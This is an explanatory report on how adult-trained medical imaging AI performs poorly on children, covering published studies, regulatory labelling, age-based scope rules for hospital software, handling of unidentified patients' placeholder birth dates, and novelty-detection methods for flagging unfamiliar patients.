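Software built for adults can mistake normal anatomy on a child's chest X-ray for disease. Radiologists judge heart size partly by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) gives the normal ratio as below 50% in adults but below 60% in newborns. It shows the X-ray of a three-month-old boy whose ratio of 50% was normal for his age. The adult software reported an enlarged heart, with an abnormality score of 56%. In a healthy four-month-old girl, the software mistook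 the thymus, an immune organ that is large in infants, for diseased lung and scored it at 88%.

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several other differences. Infants' lungs are more triangular and their diaphragms sit higher. Young children often can't hold their breath for a scan, so the image may be blurred and the lungs look cloudier. The bones of a growing spine can be slightly wedge-shaped, which software built for adults may mistake for a fracture.

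Disease can also look different in children. Hardie, Trout and colleagues found that lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults. Their study is included in the review by Laborie and colleagues.

Radiographers use less radiation on children, which reduces contrast, but two results suggest that this is a minor reason the tools perform worse on them. Salman, Nguyen and colleagues simulated lower doses on CT scans of 30 adolescents, and a commercial nodule finder detected 24–27% of nodules whether the scans used the full dose or a quarter of it. The other result comes from an experiment on enlarged hearts that Stanley Hua, Lauren Erdman and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in April 2026.

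*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that paper, describes the method. The researchers trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on each of four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays. They then ran the models on healthy children aged up to 10, so every enlarged heart the models reported was a false alarm. Younger children had more false alarms, with a correlation of –0.93 between age and the false-alarm rate. Matching the contrast of the children's images to the adults' did not solve the problem. A blog post on the earlier version, also titled *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Lu, Hua and Erdman), put the error rate as high as 50% in the youngest group, children under about one.

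The children's X-rays came from a hospital in Vietnam and most of the adult collections from elsewhere, so the change of hospital may have caused some of the errors. That doesn't easily explain why errors were more common in younger children, since all the children were from the same hospital. The experiment was also narrow. The researchers deliberately chose a finding known to differ between adults and children, and they tested their own models rather than a product. Because the children were healthy, the experiment couldn't measure how often a model misses disease.

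### Why so few models have learned from children

The *Nature Health* study mainly counted the patients in 203 public collections of medical images. A third of the collections had no usable record of age. In the other 135, children made up 6,026 of 512,608 patients, or 1.2%, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a report on a radiology news site. Children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States.

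The shortage of children's images is worst for the most complex scans. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), a summary from Erdman's hospital, Cincinnati Children's, reports 317 adult CT images for every child's, compared with 128 for X-rays and about six for ultrasound.

Companies also train on private data, so the 1.2% doesn't measure what went into the products hospitals buy. But the shortage of public data on children makes those products harder for outsiders to check. AuntMinnie notes that the enlarged-heart experiment used the only large public collection of children's chest X-rays.

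Even the developer may not know whether a model was trained on adults. Erdman and colleagues found 16 image collections that reused images from older ones. Eight drew on sources that recorded patients' ages, but none of the eight kept them. The researchers also estimated that the data used to develop MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, included 14 children among 8,508 patients.

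### Twenty studies of adult tools on children

Laborie and colleagues searched for studies that ran adult-trained imaging models on children without retraining. They found 20, and all but two reported worse performance than in adults. Performance fell most for tools that detect small abnormalities. For example, sensitivity for lung nodules was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children.

Many of the adult figures in the review come from other papers, with other patients and scanners. Hardie and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running two nodule finders on both age groups. The older type of software caught 83.9% of nodules in adults and 68.4% in children. A deep learning model caught 95.5% in adults but only 53.1% in children, so a hospital that chose between the two on adult results would have picked the worse one for children.

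Nodule size probably explains much of this. In a related study of the 30 adolescents, Salman and colleagues found that the commercial tool caught 39% of all nodules on thin-slice CT, but 68% of those large enough to fall within the software's stated limits. Many of the missed nodules were therefore too small to be in scope, whatever the patient's age. On thicker slices, the tool still missed half the nodules within those limits.

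The effect of age is clearest for tools that outline organs. Researchers usually compare the tool's outline $A$ with an expert's outline $B$ using the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Candemir, Antani and colleagues tested an adult lung-outlining method on 161 children's X-rays, then adapted it to the shape of children's lungs. An overlap score of 1 means two outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap at all.

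| Age | Dice, adult method | Dice, adapted method |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 0.368 | 0.860 |
| 2 to 10 | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| 11 to 17 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| Adults | 0.954 | – |

By age 11, the adult method worked nearly as well on children as on adults. Kumar, Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Their adult-trained model scored 0.80–0.92 on adults, depending on the organ, and 0.07–0.65 on children aged two and under.

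The review has less evidence behind it than its 20 studies suggest, because several of them reused the same patients. Laborie and colleagues count 16 separate groups of children, but the real number may be nearer 13. They list the same 5,856 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou for both pneumonia studies, and two other pairs of studies also seem to share images.

Some of the groups were also small or unusual. The spine studies recruited mostly from clinics for children with fragile bones, and the adolescent nodule studies had 30 patients. The number of falls in performance is debatable too. A brain-mapping model scored 0.82 on children aged two to four and only 0.715–0.76 on adults in other data, but the review doesn't treat it as an exception.

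None of this is likely to overturn the finding for the youngest children, since the drops in performance are large and appear in several organs and types of scan. The figures for older children are much less certain. All 20 studies used old images, so they measured errors and not harm to patients.

### Where a chest X-ray tool goes wrong

The study by Shin and colleagues is the most useful for a hospital deciding whom to exclude, because it breaks down a commercial tool's errors by age and by finding. The tool, Lunit INSIGHT, checks chest X-rays for eight kinds of abnormality and is intended for patients aged 19 or older. The researchers ran it on 2,273 X-rays of children at a hospital in South Korea and compared the results with a pediatric radiologist's reading.

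The tool's overall accuracy in children was 87.5%, against the 97–99% that the manufacturer reports for adults. The radiologist found nothing wrong on 85% of the X-rays, so a program that called every X-ray normal would have been 85% accurate. The tool caught 67% of the abnormal X-rays.

| X-rays and findings included | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, all findings | 87.5% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
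| All ages, without heart enlargement | 89.5% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Over 2 only, without heart enlargement | 96.9% | 86.4% | 97.9% |

Excluding heart enlargement from the analysis improved the tool's results a little, and excluding the youngest children improved them far more. The 759 X-rays of children aged two and under made up a third of the total but accounted for 81.5% of the errors that remained after heart enlargement was excluded. The tool was wrong on about one in four of these X-rays, compared with about one in thirty for older children.

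The 96.9% is probably slightly too high. The researchers chose which ages to exclude after seeing where the errors were, then reported accuracy on the same X-rays. The radiologist could also see the software's output while deciding on the correct answer, which may have biased some readings towards the software's. Another hospital applying the same exclusions should expect a somewhat lower figure until it has checked its own X-rays.

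### Changing the threshold for children

A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial tool, but it may be able to change the threshold. Shin, Han and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a later version of the same software, in a study that Laborie and colleagues summarise. The standard threshold is an abnormality score of 15%. For children, the researchers lowered it to 14% for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), 11% for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) and 6% for fluid around the lung.

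In children aged two and under, the change raised sensitivity for pneumothorax only from 50% to 60%, so the tool would still miss four in ten cases of a condition that can kill a baby quickly. Such round percentages may come from only a handful of cases, and the true figures could be quite different. Even so, these results give little reason to rely on the tool.

Lowering the threshold helps only with cases that the model already scores fairly high. If the model gives a baby's collapsed lung a score of 2%, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many healthy babies. For heart enlargement, the threshold would have to go up instead, by different amounts at different ages.

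A hospital that sees only average results may have no reason to suspect that a tool works less well in babies. In the 2022 study, the tool detected 98.5% of pneumothoraces across all ages, and in the 2024 study its area under the curve was at least 0.97 for every finding in children as a whole.

Retraining works better, but normally only the manufacturer can do it. When Kumar and colleagues trained their CT model on adults and children together, it scored 0.79–0.97 across all organs and age groups, about as well as a model trained only on children. Adult images can therefore help train a children's tool, as long as the training data also includes enough images of children.

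### Should a hospital exclude every child?

Adult tools seem to do badly on older children as well as babies, so switching them off only for children under two would probably not be enough. The nodule studies included no child under four, and the commercial tool did badly on patients aged 12 to 18. Alqahtani, Messina and colleagues tested children aged 5 to 15 with a program that measures the height of the bones in the spine. It caught 18% of fractures, compared with up to 94% in adults.

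Other tools worked well on children they were not built for. Chen, Platzer and colleagues tested software that outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy, and found no significant difference in performance between adults and 26 children, the youngest aged one. The patient's position mattered much more than age. When patients lay face down or rotated, the Dice score for some organs fell to 0.1 or less in both adults and children. Under a rule that excluded children and ignored position, clinicians would have switched the tool off for children it worked on and kept using it on adults whose position made it fail.

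Two studies of thyroid nodules show that how well adult-trained software works on children depends heavily on the product. Both used ultrasound images, mostly from teenagers. Ha, Lee and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.91–0.93, close to published results in adults. Yang, Page and colleagues tested a different model and found a specificity of 36.1%, compared with 52% in an earlier adult study. Their patients were up to 21 years old, with a median age of 17.5, so immature anatomy probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

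Even the result from Yang and colleagues is not a clear case for switching the tool off. There were 56 cancers and 83 harmless nodules in the sample, which makes it possible to convert the percentages Laborie and colleagues give into approximate patient numbers:

| Reader | Cancers found (of 56) | Harmless nodules flagged (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-trained model | 49 | 53 |
| Radiologists, on average | 33 | 17 |

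The model found about 16 more cancers and raised about 36 more false alarms. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a delayed diagnosis does compared with an unnecessary biopsy. The sample included only nodules with a diagnosis confirmed from tissue. It left out harmless-looking ones that nobody thought worth a biopsy, so the model's specificity might be better in everyday use.

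Excluding all children is a sensible default for a tool that nobody has tested on them, because nobody can reliably predict whether it will behave like the head-and-neck software or the spine program. It makes less sense once a hospital has results for each age group and each finding. On the evidence from South Korea, a blanket ban would deny ten-year-olds a fairly good chest X-ray reader because it fails on babies. For children of two and under, exclusion is the right starting point for almost any imaging tool, and only good results in that age group should reverse it.

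In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned that triage software trained on adults could push important findings in children down the worklist. Laborie and colleagues found no published study that had tested whether this happens. Excluding children from the software only partly solves the problem if they share a worklist with adults, because their scans still fall back whenever the software moves an adult's scan ahead of them.

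## How is a rule that excludes children written, and where does it fail?

To keep an adult tool from being used on children, a hospital needs a scope rule, a condition that software checks before the tool runs. Comparing an age with a limit is easy. The rule fails when the recorded age is wrong, nobody knows what the limit should be, or nobody planned for a patient with no recorded age.

### The rule step by step

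A complete rule has five steps:

1. Read the patient's date of birth and work out their age on the day of the scan or test.
2. Check that the age is plausible. A negative age, or one above 120, points to a typing error or a placeholder.
3. Compare the age with the range in which somebody has validated the tool.
4. Run the tool, run it with a warning, or block it.
5. Record the age, its source and the reason for the decision.

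The rule has to use the patient's age on the day of the scan because hospitals keep old images. If a radiologist runs an adult tool on an X-ray that a 20-year-old had when she was nine, software that checks her current age won't exclude the image.

A sepsis alert usually takes the date of birth from the hospital record. An imaging tool may have only the header, a set of text fields stored with the image. The header has fields for date of birth and age, but either can be blank. In DICOM, the standard format for medical images, the age field holds three digits and a letter, so 018M means 18 months and 018Y means 18 years. Software that drops the letter would treat a toddler as an adult. Comparing the header with the hospital record would catch that mistake but not a wrong date of birth, because scanners usually copy the date from the hospital's own systems.

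Warnings can also vary in strength. The *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* grades the safeguards in prescribing software on five levels, from no support to a hard stop that prevents the prescriber from continuing, and a scope rule could use the same scale.

Recording why a tool didn't run lets staff distinguish "not analysed" from "nothing found". In its Image IntelliGently campaign on AI for children, the American College of Radiology advises hospitals to check whether radiologists and technologists know that a tool isn't running on children.

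The rule may sit outside the tool. BriefCase-Triage, made by the Israeli company Aidoc, checks CT scans for unexpected blood clots in the lungs. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's February 2025 clearance summary, the current version contains only the algorithm. A separate platform fetches the images, and the tool receives them already filtered. If a hospital puts its age limit in that filter, whoever configures the platform can change the limit without touching the tool, and perhaps without telling the oversight body that approved it.

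An update can also break the rule by accident. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists software releases and hospital policy changes among the causes of faults in alerts, which depend on conditions similar to the rule's. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* cites a 2016 analysis by Wright and colleagues, which found existing checks inadequate to catch faults in decision-support software before they reached users. An easy precaution is to test the rule after every update on a few made-up patients, including one who turns 18 tomorrow, one who turned 18 today and one with no date of birth.

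### Labels rarely supply the limit

An age limit would normally appear in a device's indications for use, the official statement of what it is for and on whom. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the 952 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024, 948 of which had statements available.

| Age information in the statement | Devices | Example |
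|---|---|---|
| None | 565 | – |
| A broad description in words | 224 | "adult patients" |
| A minimum age only | 134 | "18 years and older" |
| A minimum and a maximum age | 22 | "5 - 67 years old" |
| A narrow group in words | 3 | "newborns" |

Only 156 of the statements, about one in six, give a minimum age that a programmer could copy. If a statement says only "adult patients", somebody still has to choose the cutoff age. The 59.6% of statements that don't mention age are harder to interpret, because the company may never have considered children or the software's task may not depend much on age.

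Only 42 of the 952 devices, or 4.4%, had labels that specifically covered patients aged 0 to 17, and 35 of those were also for adults. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024), which used a slightly earlier version of the same list, counted 149 of 876 devices, or 17.0%, as labelled for children.

Most of the gap comes from labels such as "patients of all ages". Zapotoczny and colleagues counted these 102 devices separately, and adding them to the 42 gives 144, or 15% of the total, close to the earlier figure. The two teams also used different material. Brewster and colleagues classified devices from the FDA's approval documents and found 49.7% silent on children, while Zapotoczny and colleagues used only the indications statement. A device whose documents mention age only outside that statement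 would count as silent in the newer study but perhaps not in the older one.

A device labelled for children may not have been tested on them. Of the 149 devices in the earlier study, 28 had reported test data that included children, 22 had reported data from adults only, and the documents for the other 99 were unclear. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* states that only one in five devices incorporated children's data. This overstates the evidence, because the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 85%, depending on the 99 unclear cases. Conversely, twelve devices not labelled for children had reported test data that included children.

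Even a clear minimum age may have little evidence behind it. BriefCase-Triage is for patients aged 18 and older, and Aidoc tested it on 498 scans of patients aged 18 to 90 (mean age 61.7, standard deviation 17.2). If the ages roughly followed a bell curve, fewer than ten of the scans came from patients under 25. The test is good evidence for a 60-year-old but gives little reason to think the tool becomes reliable at 18.

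Before writing the rule, a hospital therefore needs to ask the manufacturer how many patients of each age were in the test data. Brewster and Florence Bourgeois, the senior researcher on the earlier study, recommend checking the device's documentation, but their results suggest that it often doesn't give these numbers. The American College of Radiology wants every label to state which ages the device was tested on and which it is suitable for, but only regulators can require this.

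### Who counts as a child

American regulators don't agree on what a child is, which is a further problem for rules written in words. Zapotoczny and colleagues list three official definitions, and the table adds two others.

| Where the definition applies | Who counts as a child |
|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Anyone under 22 |
| FDA, drugs | Anyone aged 0 to 16 |
| US federal research rules | Anyone below the legal age of consent to the treatment or procedure, which varies by state |
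| Both studies of AI device labels | Anyone under 18 |
| NEWS2 early-warning score | Anyone under 16 |

The number of pediatric devices depends considerably on the definition used. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices indicated for some patients under 22, the FDA's age limit for pediatric devices. Of these, 74 were labelled for people aged 18 and over, so 42 covered anyone younger. The FDA's definition therefore gives nearly three times as many pediatric devices as a definition limited to patients under 18.

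Minimum ages also differ between individual products. Innolitics' *K252366* (2025), an entry in a database of FDA device documents, lists a minimum age of 22 for a tool that checks abdominal CT scans. Another Innolitics entry lists the same minimum for Annalise Enterprise, which checks brain scans. If a hospital ran both alongside the lung tool BriefCase-Triage, a 19-year-old scanned from head to pelvis after a car crash would be in scope for the lung tool but not for the other two. A shared "adult" setting would be wrong for at least one of them, so each tool needs its own minimum age.

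### Where to draw the line

For a tool that nobody has tested on children, 18 is a reasonable minimum age unless the label sets a higher one. It's easy to explain and needs no local data.

Excluding only children aged two and under might be enough for some tools, such as the chest X-ray software tested in South Korea. But a hospital would need results for each tool, and ideally for each finding, before lowering the age limit that far.

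Software built for children often uses several age groups instead of a single age cutoff. Philips (2019) describes a program for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that divides children into 12 age groups measured in hours, days, weeks, months and years. It uses the patient's age to set normal limits for heart rate, the timing of each beat and the size of the signals. A hospital can't add these limits to an adult model, but it can use several age bands in its scope rule. It might, for instance, block a tool for patients under three, show its output with a warning for those aged three to 17 and run it normally from 18, though the middle band is only useful if clinicians heed the warnings.

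A few manufacturers use body size. Zapotoczny and colleagues found six such devices, three with size limits instead of an age range and three with both. One example is a limit to patients over 10 kg and 110 cm. An average child passes 10 kg soon after the first birthday but doesn't reach 110 cm until about five, so for most children height determines when they qualify.

A size limit makes sense when a tool fails because a child's organs or nodules are small, but it's less helpful when the problem is immaturity. It could admit a tall seven-year-old, whose growth plates software might mistake for fractures, and exclude a very short adult whose bones have finished growing. An advantage of size is that staff can measure an unconscious child whose date of birth nobody knows.

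### When no age is available

ECG machines have had to handle missing ages for years, and several manufacturers have them assume the patient is an adult. The manual for the ZOLL X Series, a portable defibrillator, restricts automatic interpretation to adults, but the software assumes an age of 45 if none is entered. A paramedic who records a child's ECG without entering an age will therefore get an interpretation meant for a middle-aged adult. According to another Philips manual, the software applies adult criteria if the patient is 16 or older "or if no age is specified".

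Mortara Instrument's *Physician's Guide to VERITAS with Adult and Pediatric Resting ECG Interpretation* (2015) describes a more careful version of the same choice. When no age is entered, the software assumes 40 but states in the report that the interpretation used a default age. If someone enters "0 years", it assumes six months and adds a similar statement.

An ECG machine that assumes the patient is an adult is easier to defend than most AI tools that do the same, because the person using the machine can usually see when a patient is a child and disregard its interpretation. A radiologist looking at a worklist may never see the patient, and a sepsis alert may go to a nurse responsible for a whole ward.

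Unidentified patients are uncommon on an ordinary day. *Prehospital Facial Recognition Technology* puts them at 0.14% to 0.54% of emergency department visits in North America, or roughly three to ten a week in a department with 100,000 visits a year. They are much more common in a mass-casualty incident. *Simulation study of a low‐tech and reliable identification coding method* included casualties with an incomplete name, sex or age in its exercise because such gaps are common in real incidents.

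### A child who looks like an adult to the software

Suppose that an unconscious seven-year-old arrives after an explosion in October 2026, with no parent and no identification. The registration system requires a date of birth, so the clerk enters a placeholder. NHS Improvement's *Patient Safety Alert unknown or unidentified patients*, sent to English hospitals in December 2018, describes the old convention of using 1 January 1900 for adults and 1 January 2000 for children. It calls the convention impractical, because laboratory systems can reject 1900 as implausible and 2000 no longer indicates a child. Here is what an adult tool with a minimum age of 18 would do with each date:

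| Patient | Date entered | Calculated age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown adult, old convention | 1 January 1900 | 126 | Blocked as implausible |
| Unknown child, old convention | 1 January 2000 | 26 | Runs |
| Child who looks about 11 | 1 January 2015 | 11 | Blocked as too young |
| Adult who looks about 76 | 1 January 1950 | 76 | Runs |

Under the old convention, the rule blocks the tool for the adult and lets it run on the child, the opposite of what the hospital intended. The plausibility check doesn't catch the error, because 26 is an ordinary age.

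A wrong date of birth also affects the tool's inputs. NHS Improvement warns that a standard date of birth can lead staff to misinterpret laboratory results, because normal ranges depend on age. The clinician and the tool could then both miss the same abnormal creatinine result.

The alert recommends combining 1 January with an estimated year of birth. This is a big improvement, but it makes patients look slightly too old. A girl born in December 2008 is still 17 in October 2026, but if the clerk guesses the year correctly and enters 1 January 2008, the software will treat her as 18. A ten-month-old born in December 2025 would be recorded as 21 months old. NHS Wales' *Safer Temporary Identification Criteria for Unknown or Unidentified Patients* (2023) partly deals with this by asking for an estimate in months for babies under one.

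Clerks will also guess the year wrong, especially for teenagers. A rule can allow for this by running the tool only when

$$\hat{a} - m \geq L$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the estimated age, $m$ is a margin for error and $L$ is the minimum age. With a margin of five years and a minimum of 18, the tool would run only on unidentified patients who looked at least 23.

To apply the margin, the software has to know that the age is an estimate. A birth date of 1 January isn't a reliable sign, because some people were born that day and official papers sometimes give it when nobody recorded the real date. The patient number is a better clue. NHS Wales suggests starting temporary numbers with "e", which a scope rule could easily detect.

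The placeholder failure follows from the dates and the arithmetic, but none of the documented errors with unidentified patients described here involved an AI tool. Mahajan, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Unidentified but Not Unknown*, reviewed 20 trauma patients, aged 14 to 76, who were registered under temporary names at a Birmingham hospital between June and August 2025. One received the wrong medication because staff confused two temporary names. The audit covered naming and merging records but not dates of birth, so it can't show whether the old placeholders are still in use. The *National learning report* from HSSIB, England's health safety investigators, excluded temporary identification because HSSIB's earlier investigations hadn't considered it.

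The rule can also fail when a patient is misidentified, even if every date is correct. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a clinician mistook a newborn's record, headed "Jane Doe", for the mother's and ordered psychiatric drugs for the baby. A check on the age in that record might have stopped the order, but it would not exclude a child whose scan was filed in an adult's record.

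### Block or run?

If the age is missing or implausible, the choice depends on how many of these patients are children and how much harm the tool does them. Let $p$ be the share who are children, $b$ the average benefit of running the tool on an adult and $h$ the average harm of running it on a child. Running is better on average if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If the harm to a child is nine times the benefit to an adult, running the tool makes sense only when fewer than 10% of the patients are children. In a group the size of the Birmingham audit, two children would reach that limit. The share of children might be close to zero after a factory fire and could be nearly 100% after a school bus crash. A fixed default can't suit both, and nobody is likely to have good figures for $b$ and $h$.

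Staff can assess these patients individually, and anyone at the bedside can tell a seven-year-old from an adult. The best rule is probably to block the tool when the age is missing, implausible or a known placeholder, until a staff member who has seen the patient confirms that the patient is clearly an adult. The tool would stay blocked for teenagers and others whose age is in doubt.

That adds a task at a very busy time. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, a senior emergency doctor at Boston Medical Center said the hospital had struggled to get names into the system fast enough to order tests (*The Hospitalist*, *Emergency department electronic record systems fell short in Boston bombings*). But a hospital may have a rough age before the patient arrives. *Concrete silo collapse* describes a Danish incident in which a coordinating physician used a digital tool to send hospitals the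 age, sex and suspected injuries of incoming casualties. The patient's location can provide another check. *Emergency preparedness, resilience and response guidance for UK hospital transfusion teams* recommends sending children who need admission to a children's ward or a designated area, so software could flag any patient there who is recorded as a 26-year-old. Software that recognises a child from the image or readings could be another safeguard.

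If the tool reorders a shared worklist, blocking a child's scan can leave it waiting behind adults' scans. ACR's *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022) describes this danger. A blocked scan should therefore carry a visible note that the software has not analysed it, and a person should decide how urgent it is. Blocking a sepsis alert does much less harm, because the alert would do little good in the first hours after an explosion.

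The rule also has to run again when the police or a relative identifies the patient and the real date of birth replaces the estimate. If the patient turns out to be a child, the hospital should withdraw any result from the tool and tell whoever saw it. Hospitals can't count on finding out quickly. In Birmingham, staff successfully merged the temporary record with the patient's real identity in 15 of the 20 cases, but they often didn't properly record when. In one case they never completed the merge.

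## Can software recognise a patient unlike those it was trained on?

An age limit works only if somebody has recorded the patient's age correctly. A novelty detector instead scores how much the data the tool receives for each case differ from its training data, and the software withholds the tool's output if the score passes a threshold. In principle, this could withhold an adult tool's results for an unidentified baby or a scan from an unfamiliar machine, even if nobody had written a rule for either. The evidence so far suggests that detectors miss too many unfamiliar patients to replace an age rule, but can catch some patients whom no rule covers.

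### Distance from the training data

The most direct method measures how far a case lies from the average training case. Plain differences would mislead, because 20 extra heartbeats a minute matter much less than 20 extra breaths, and because some measurements tend to rise together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's measurements, $\mu$ is the averages of those measurements in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. With a single measurement, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between the patient's value and the average.

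Suppose the adults in the training data have an average pulse of 85 (standard deviation 20) and an average breathing rate of 18 (standard deviation 5), with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The table applies the formula to the imaginary six-month-old who scored 9 on NEWS2 when she was healthy, and to an adult with pneumonia who takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart.

| Patient | Pulse | Breaths per minute | Distance |
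|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy baby | 135 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Same baby, exhausted and close to cardiac arrest | 80 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Adult with pneumonia on a beta-blocker | 50 | 28 | 3.8 |

If the adults' measurements follow a bell curve, 5% of adults lie further out than 2.4. A detector with that threshold would flag the healthy baby. It would also flag the adult, whose slow pulse and fast breathing are not extreme but rarely occur together. The dying baby would pass, because her readings are closer to the adult average than those of nine in ten adults. The detector might flag her if the tool also received her blood pressure of 60, but adults in shock can have similar readings.

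Images contain too many pixels for the formula to work on them directly, so developers usually apply it to features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image on the way to its answer. The detector can then pick up only differences that affect those features, and a network trained to find lung nodules may have no features that reflect the size of the ribcage.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

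Another method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and see whether they agree. If model $i$ of $N$ gives a probability $p_i$ and the average is $\bar{p}$, the disagreement is the variance:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

Suppose ten models estimate the chance of pneumonia. For one patient, five give 90% and five give 10%. For another, all ten give 50%. The average is 50% for both patients, but the variance is 0.16 for the first and zero for the second. The models have learned different rules that produce similar estimates on most of the training data but conflicting estimates for the first patient. The second patient is a borderline case according to all ten models.

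An ensemble can fail to recognise an unfamiliar case because its members learn from the same patients. If none of them learned from a baby with a collapsed lung, all ten may give the baby a probability of 2–4%. The variance between their predictions is then almost zero, and the ensemble looks as reliable as it does on a healthy adult.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The developer keeps back some calibration cases with known diagnoses and uses them to choose a threshold. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, give the basic form:

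$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, j : s_j(x) > t \,\}, \qquad P\big(Y \in \mathcal{T}(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The model gives diagnosis $j$ a score $s_j(x)$, and the set $\mathcal{T}(x)$ contains every diagnosis that scores above $t$. The developer chooses $t$ so that the set includes the true diagnosis $Y$ for at least $1-\alpha$ of patients. For a 90% guarantee with 1,000 calibration cases, $t$ is roughly the value that the correct diagnosis scored above in 900 of them. A new patient's set gives a clear answer if it contains only pneumonia, but a radiologist needs to decide if it contains pneumonia, collapsed lung and normal.

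The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but it assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, as if somebody had shuffled them together. An infant breaks that assumption if the tool was calibrated on adults, and so does a wave of patients with a new disease. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails under any such shift.

Including infants in the calibration doesn't fully solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all patients. If 30 of 1,000 patients are infants and the set contains the right diagnosis for 892 of the 970 adults (92%), it needs to contain it for only 8 of the infants to reach 90% overall. A developer can calibrate infants separately, but, as *VIDS-Seg* points out, that works only if the software's input identifies the infants, in which case a scope rule could have excluded them.

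### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set a detector's threshold by running it on ordinary adults kept out of training and accepting a fixed share of false flags. This is convenient because it requires no data on children, but it doesn't show how many children the detector will catch.

Among the same 1,000 patients, a threshold that flags 5% of adults would flag about 48 adults. If it also flags 60% of infants, it would catch 18 of the 30, and the other 12 would go through the adult tool with no warning. About a quarter of the flagged patients would be infants. The table shows the results for other thresholds, assuming that the scores of adults and infants follow bell curves with the same spread.

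| Share of adults flagged | Adults flagged | Infants flagged | Infants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 48 | 18 | 12 |
| 10% | 97 | 22 | 8 |
| 20% | 194 | 26 | 4 |

To catch 95% of the infants, the detector would have to flag about 40% of adults, and few hospitals would keep a tool that withheld its answer that often. An age rule catches every infant whose age is recorded correctly and flags no adults, so it should run first, and the detector should check the patients it doesn't block. If 27 of the 30 infants have a correct date of birth and the other three have a placeholder that makes them look like adults, the rule would block the 27 and the detector would catch about two of the other three.

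Detectors are most useful for differences that no field in the record describes. For example, an adult's heart may be on the right side of the chest, a child's scan may be filed in an adult's record, or a patient may be lying face down, which caused the head-and-neck radiotherapy software to fail in both adults and children. A rule could cover any of these if somebody anticipated it and the hospital reliably recorded it, but usually neither is true.

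Whether 60% detection is realistic depends on the detector and on what it has to detect. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing detectors on four collections of skin and tissue images, using diseases left out of training as the unfamiliar cases. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar cases, the best detector accepted 72.6% of unfamiliar ones on average, so it caught about 27%. At that rate, it would catch about 8 of the 30 infants. An infant's body may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a new skin disease, so the real figure could be better, but a hospital shouldn't assume so.

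CHILD stands for Clinical Human-In-the-Loop Decision and is unrelated to children. The method sends up to 5% of cases to a physician, choosing those that the detector only just accepted. The software stores the features of each reviewed case. When a later case closely resembles one that the physician judged out of scope, the software lowers the new case's score, without retraining the model. This reduced the share of unfamiliar cases accepted from 72.6% to 60.3%, but results varied widely between image collections. The share fell from 51% to 22% on one collection of tissue images, but only from 76% to 74% on one of the skin collections.

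Choosing cases for review at random, with the same correction afterwards, brought the average down to 62.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having some confirmed cases to compare with, rather than from how they were chosen. Ye and colleagues used the collections' own labels in place of physicians, so every review was instant and correct. A real hospital would need somebody to review 50 cases in every 1,000, which would be difficult in a surge.

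### A sepsis model that withholds its score

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, has a novelty detector built in. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how it works. Every hour, the software collects 40 items about the patient, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. It then reduces the weight of old measurements by multiplying each by

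$$f(\delta) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta/24}}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since staff took the measurement and $\alpha$ is a number the model learns for each kind of measurement. A new reading keeps its full weight. With $\alpha = 1$, a day-old reading keeps 54%. COMPOSER stores readings as distances from the average, so this pulls an old reading towards the average. It also fills in measurements that nobody has taken with the average value. A patient whom staff have barely examined could therefore look unremarkable, which is one reason the model needs a way to withhold its score.

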